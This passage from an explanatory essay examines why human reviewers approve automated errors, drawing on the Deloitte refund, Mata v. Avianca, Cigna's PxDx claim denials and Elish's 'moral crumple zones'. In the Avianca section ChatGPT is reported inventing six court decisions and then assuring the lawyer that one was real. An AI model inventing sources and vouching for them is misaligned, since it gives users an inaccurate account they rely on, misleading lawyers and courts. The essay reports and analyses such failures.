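Deloitte paid back A$97,587, or 22% of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which cites evidence given to a Senate hearing. The refund does not account for the damage to Deloitte's reputation or the work of correcting the report. DEWR was still publishing corrections in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

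### Lawyers who cited cases that don't exist

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the passenger, used ChatGPT for research and, in a March 2023 filing, cited six court decisions that it had invented. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca was the human in the loop, because the court would not have accepted the document without a qualified lawyer's signature.

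Looking up six citations in a legal database takes perhaps 15 minutes. Schwartz tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. He told the court he hadn't realized that it could invent cases. His firm's research service also gave limited access to federal decisions. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, read the draft for flow and grammar but didn't check the citations.

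The airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the decisions. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers who had cited them, along with their firm, $5,000. He accepted that lawyers may use AI for help, and penalized them largely for standing by the cases after others questioned them.

That publicity didn't stop the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025, when several new ones were arriving each day. At just three a day, the total would be above 1,500 by December 2026, though this is an extrapolation. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no colleague to review the filing and often no access to a legal database.

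### Health-insurance claims refused in batches

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the US health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to check claims. It compared the diagnosis on a bill with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna considered necessary for that diagnosis. When they didn't match, it passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. According to internal records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

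A doctor could have opened the patient's file to check whether anything in it justified the test. If that took five minutes, the 300,000 refusals would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. At 1.2 seconds each, they took 100 hours. The software presented refusals in batches, and a former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 took about ten seconds. The doctors also had little chance of learning about their mistakes, since few patients appeal.

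Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it speeds up payment to doctors, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. The program does seem to have been a fixed list of rules, so the case is evidence about how people approve automated recommendations in bulk, whether or not AI produces them. A mistake in the list would recur in every claim it applied to, like the shared errors in the invoice example.

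Patients sued, alleging that Cigna's doctors had not really reviewed their claims. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of one lawsuit and let others continue. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling isn't a finding that the doctors failed to review anything, and the 1.2 seconds remains a figure from reporting. Neither the ruling nor the figure shows how many of the refusals were wrong. Some of the bills may have been for tests that the patient's plan didn't cover, and a doctor who opened every file might have refused most of them too.

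### The missing denominator

These cases show that a capable person with a reason to check can still approve errors that a few minutes of checking would have caught. They can't establish how often this happens, because the number of decisions made without incident is unknown.

A database of court decisions can't show what share of invented citations lawyers remove before filing (c), because nobody reports the ones they remove. Suppose AI tools produce 10,000 invented citations in a year and lawyers remove 95% of them. Courts then receive 500, the same number they would receive if the tools produced only 500 and lawyers removed none. The database would look the same in both cases, although c is 0.95 in the first and zero in the second.

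A rising count of incidents is just as hard to interpret, because reviewers may be getting worse, more people may be using AI, or opponents may have learned to look for errors. According to Rutgers, the share of employed Americans who use AI for work has grown from 32% to 44%. That growth would raise the number of incidents even if everyone checked as carefully as before.

Mistakes that nobody discovers are missing too. The court cases came to light because opposing lawyers are paid to challenge the other side's citations, and Deloitte's errors because the report was public and an expert read it. Fewer outsiders check the work of accounts payable. A supplier whose genuine invoice is rejected will complain within weeks, but one that is paid twice may say nothing. A company that judged its clerks by complaints would therefore hear mostly about the $100 mistakes and rarely about the $20,000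 ones.

### Whether the person who signs deserves the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

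One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which early accounts blamed largely on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators made mistakes while relying on misleading information from a display that somebody else had designed. On this view, a company that adds an approver to an AI system may gain someone to blame without reducing the chance of an error.

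The evidence is mixed on whether people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. In Lee's survey, 116 of the 319 participants said they had thought critically to avoid a bad outcome, more than gave any single reason for not thinking critically. One pharmacist double-checked an AI-written training record because a mistake could have led to suspension. But holding airline pilots accountable made no significant difference to their errors, and LoDuca did not check his filing even though his signature made him answerable to the court.

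The two positions conflict less when we consider what the reviewer could have done. LoDuca had the citations, a way to look them up and enough time, so it was fair to hold him responsible, and the prospect of blame might have changed what he did if he had thought about it. A doctor whose employer expects thousands of sign-offs a week is more like Elish's operator. Blaming that doctor would do little to protect the next patient unless the employer also changed the quota.

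Blaming reviewers for errors they can't detect can even cause more errors. Suppose a company punishes clerks for every forged invoice they pay, including forgeries that nobody could detect from the documents on screen. The clerks can't raise c by looking harder, but they can protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly unusual, which raises d and harms suppliers. The company would do better to hold clerks responsible for the checks they can make, such as opening the delivery note, and whoever sets their workload responsible for giving them enough time.
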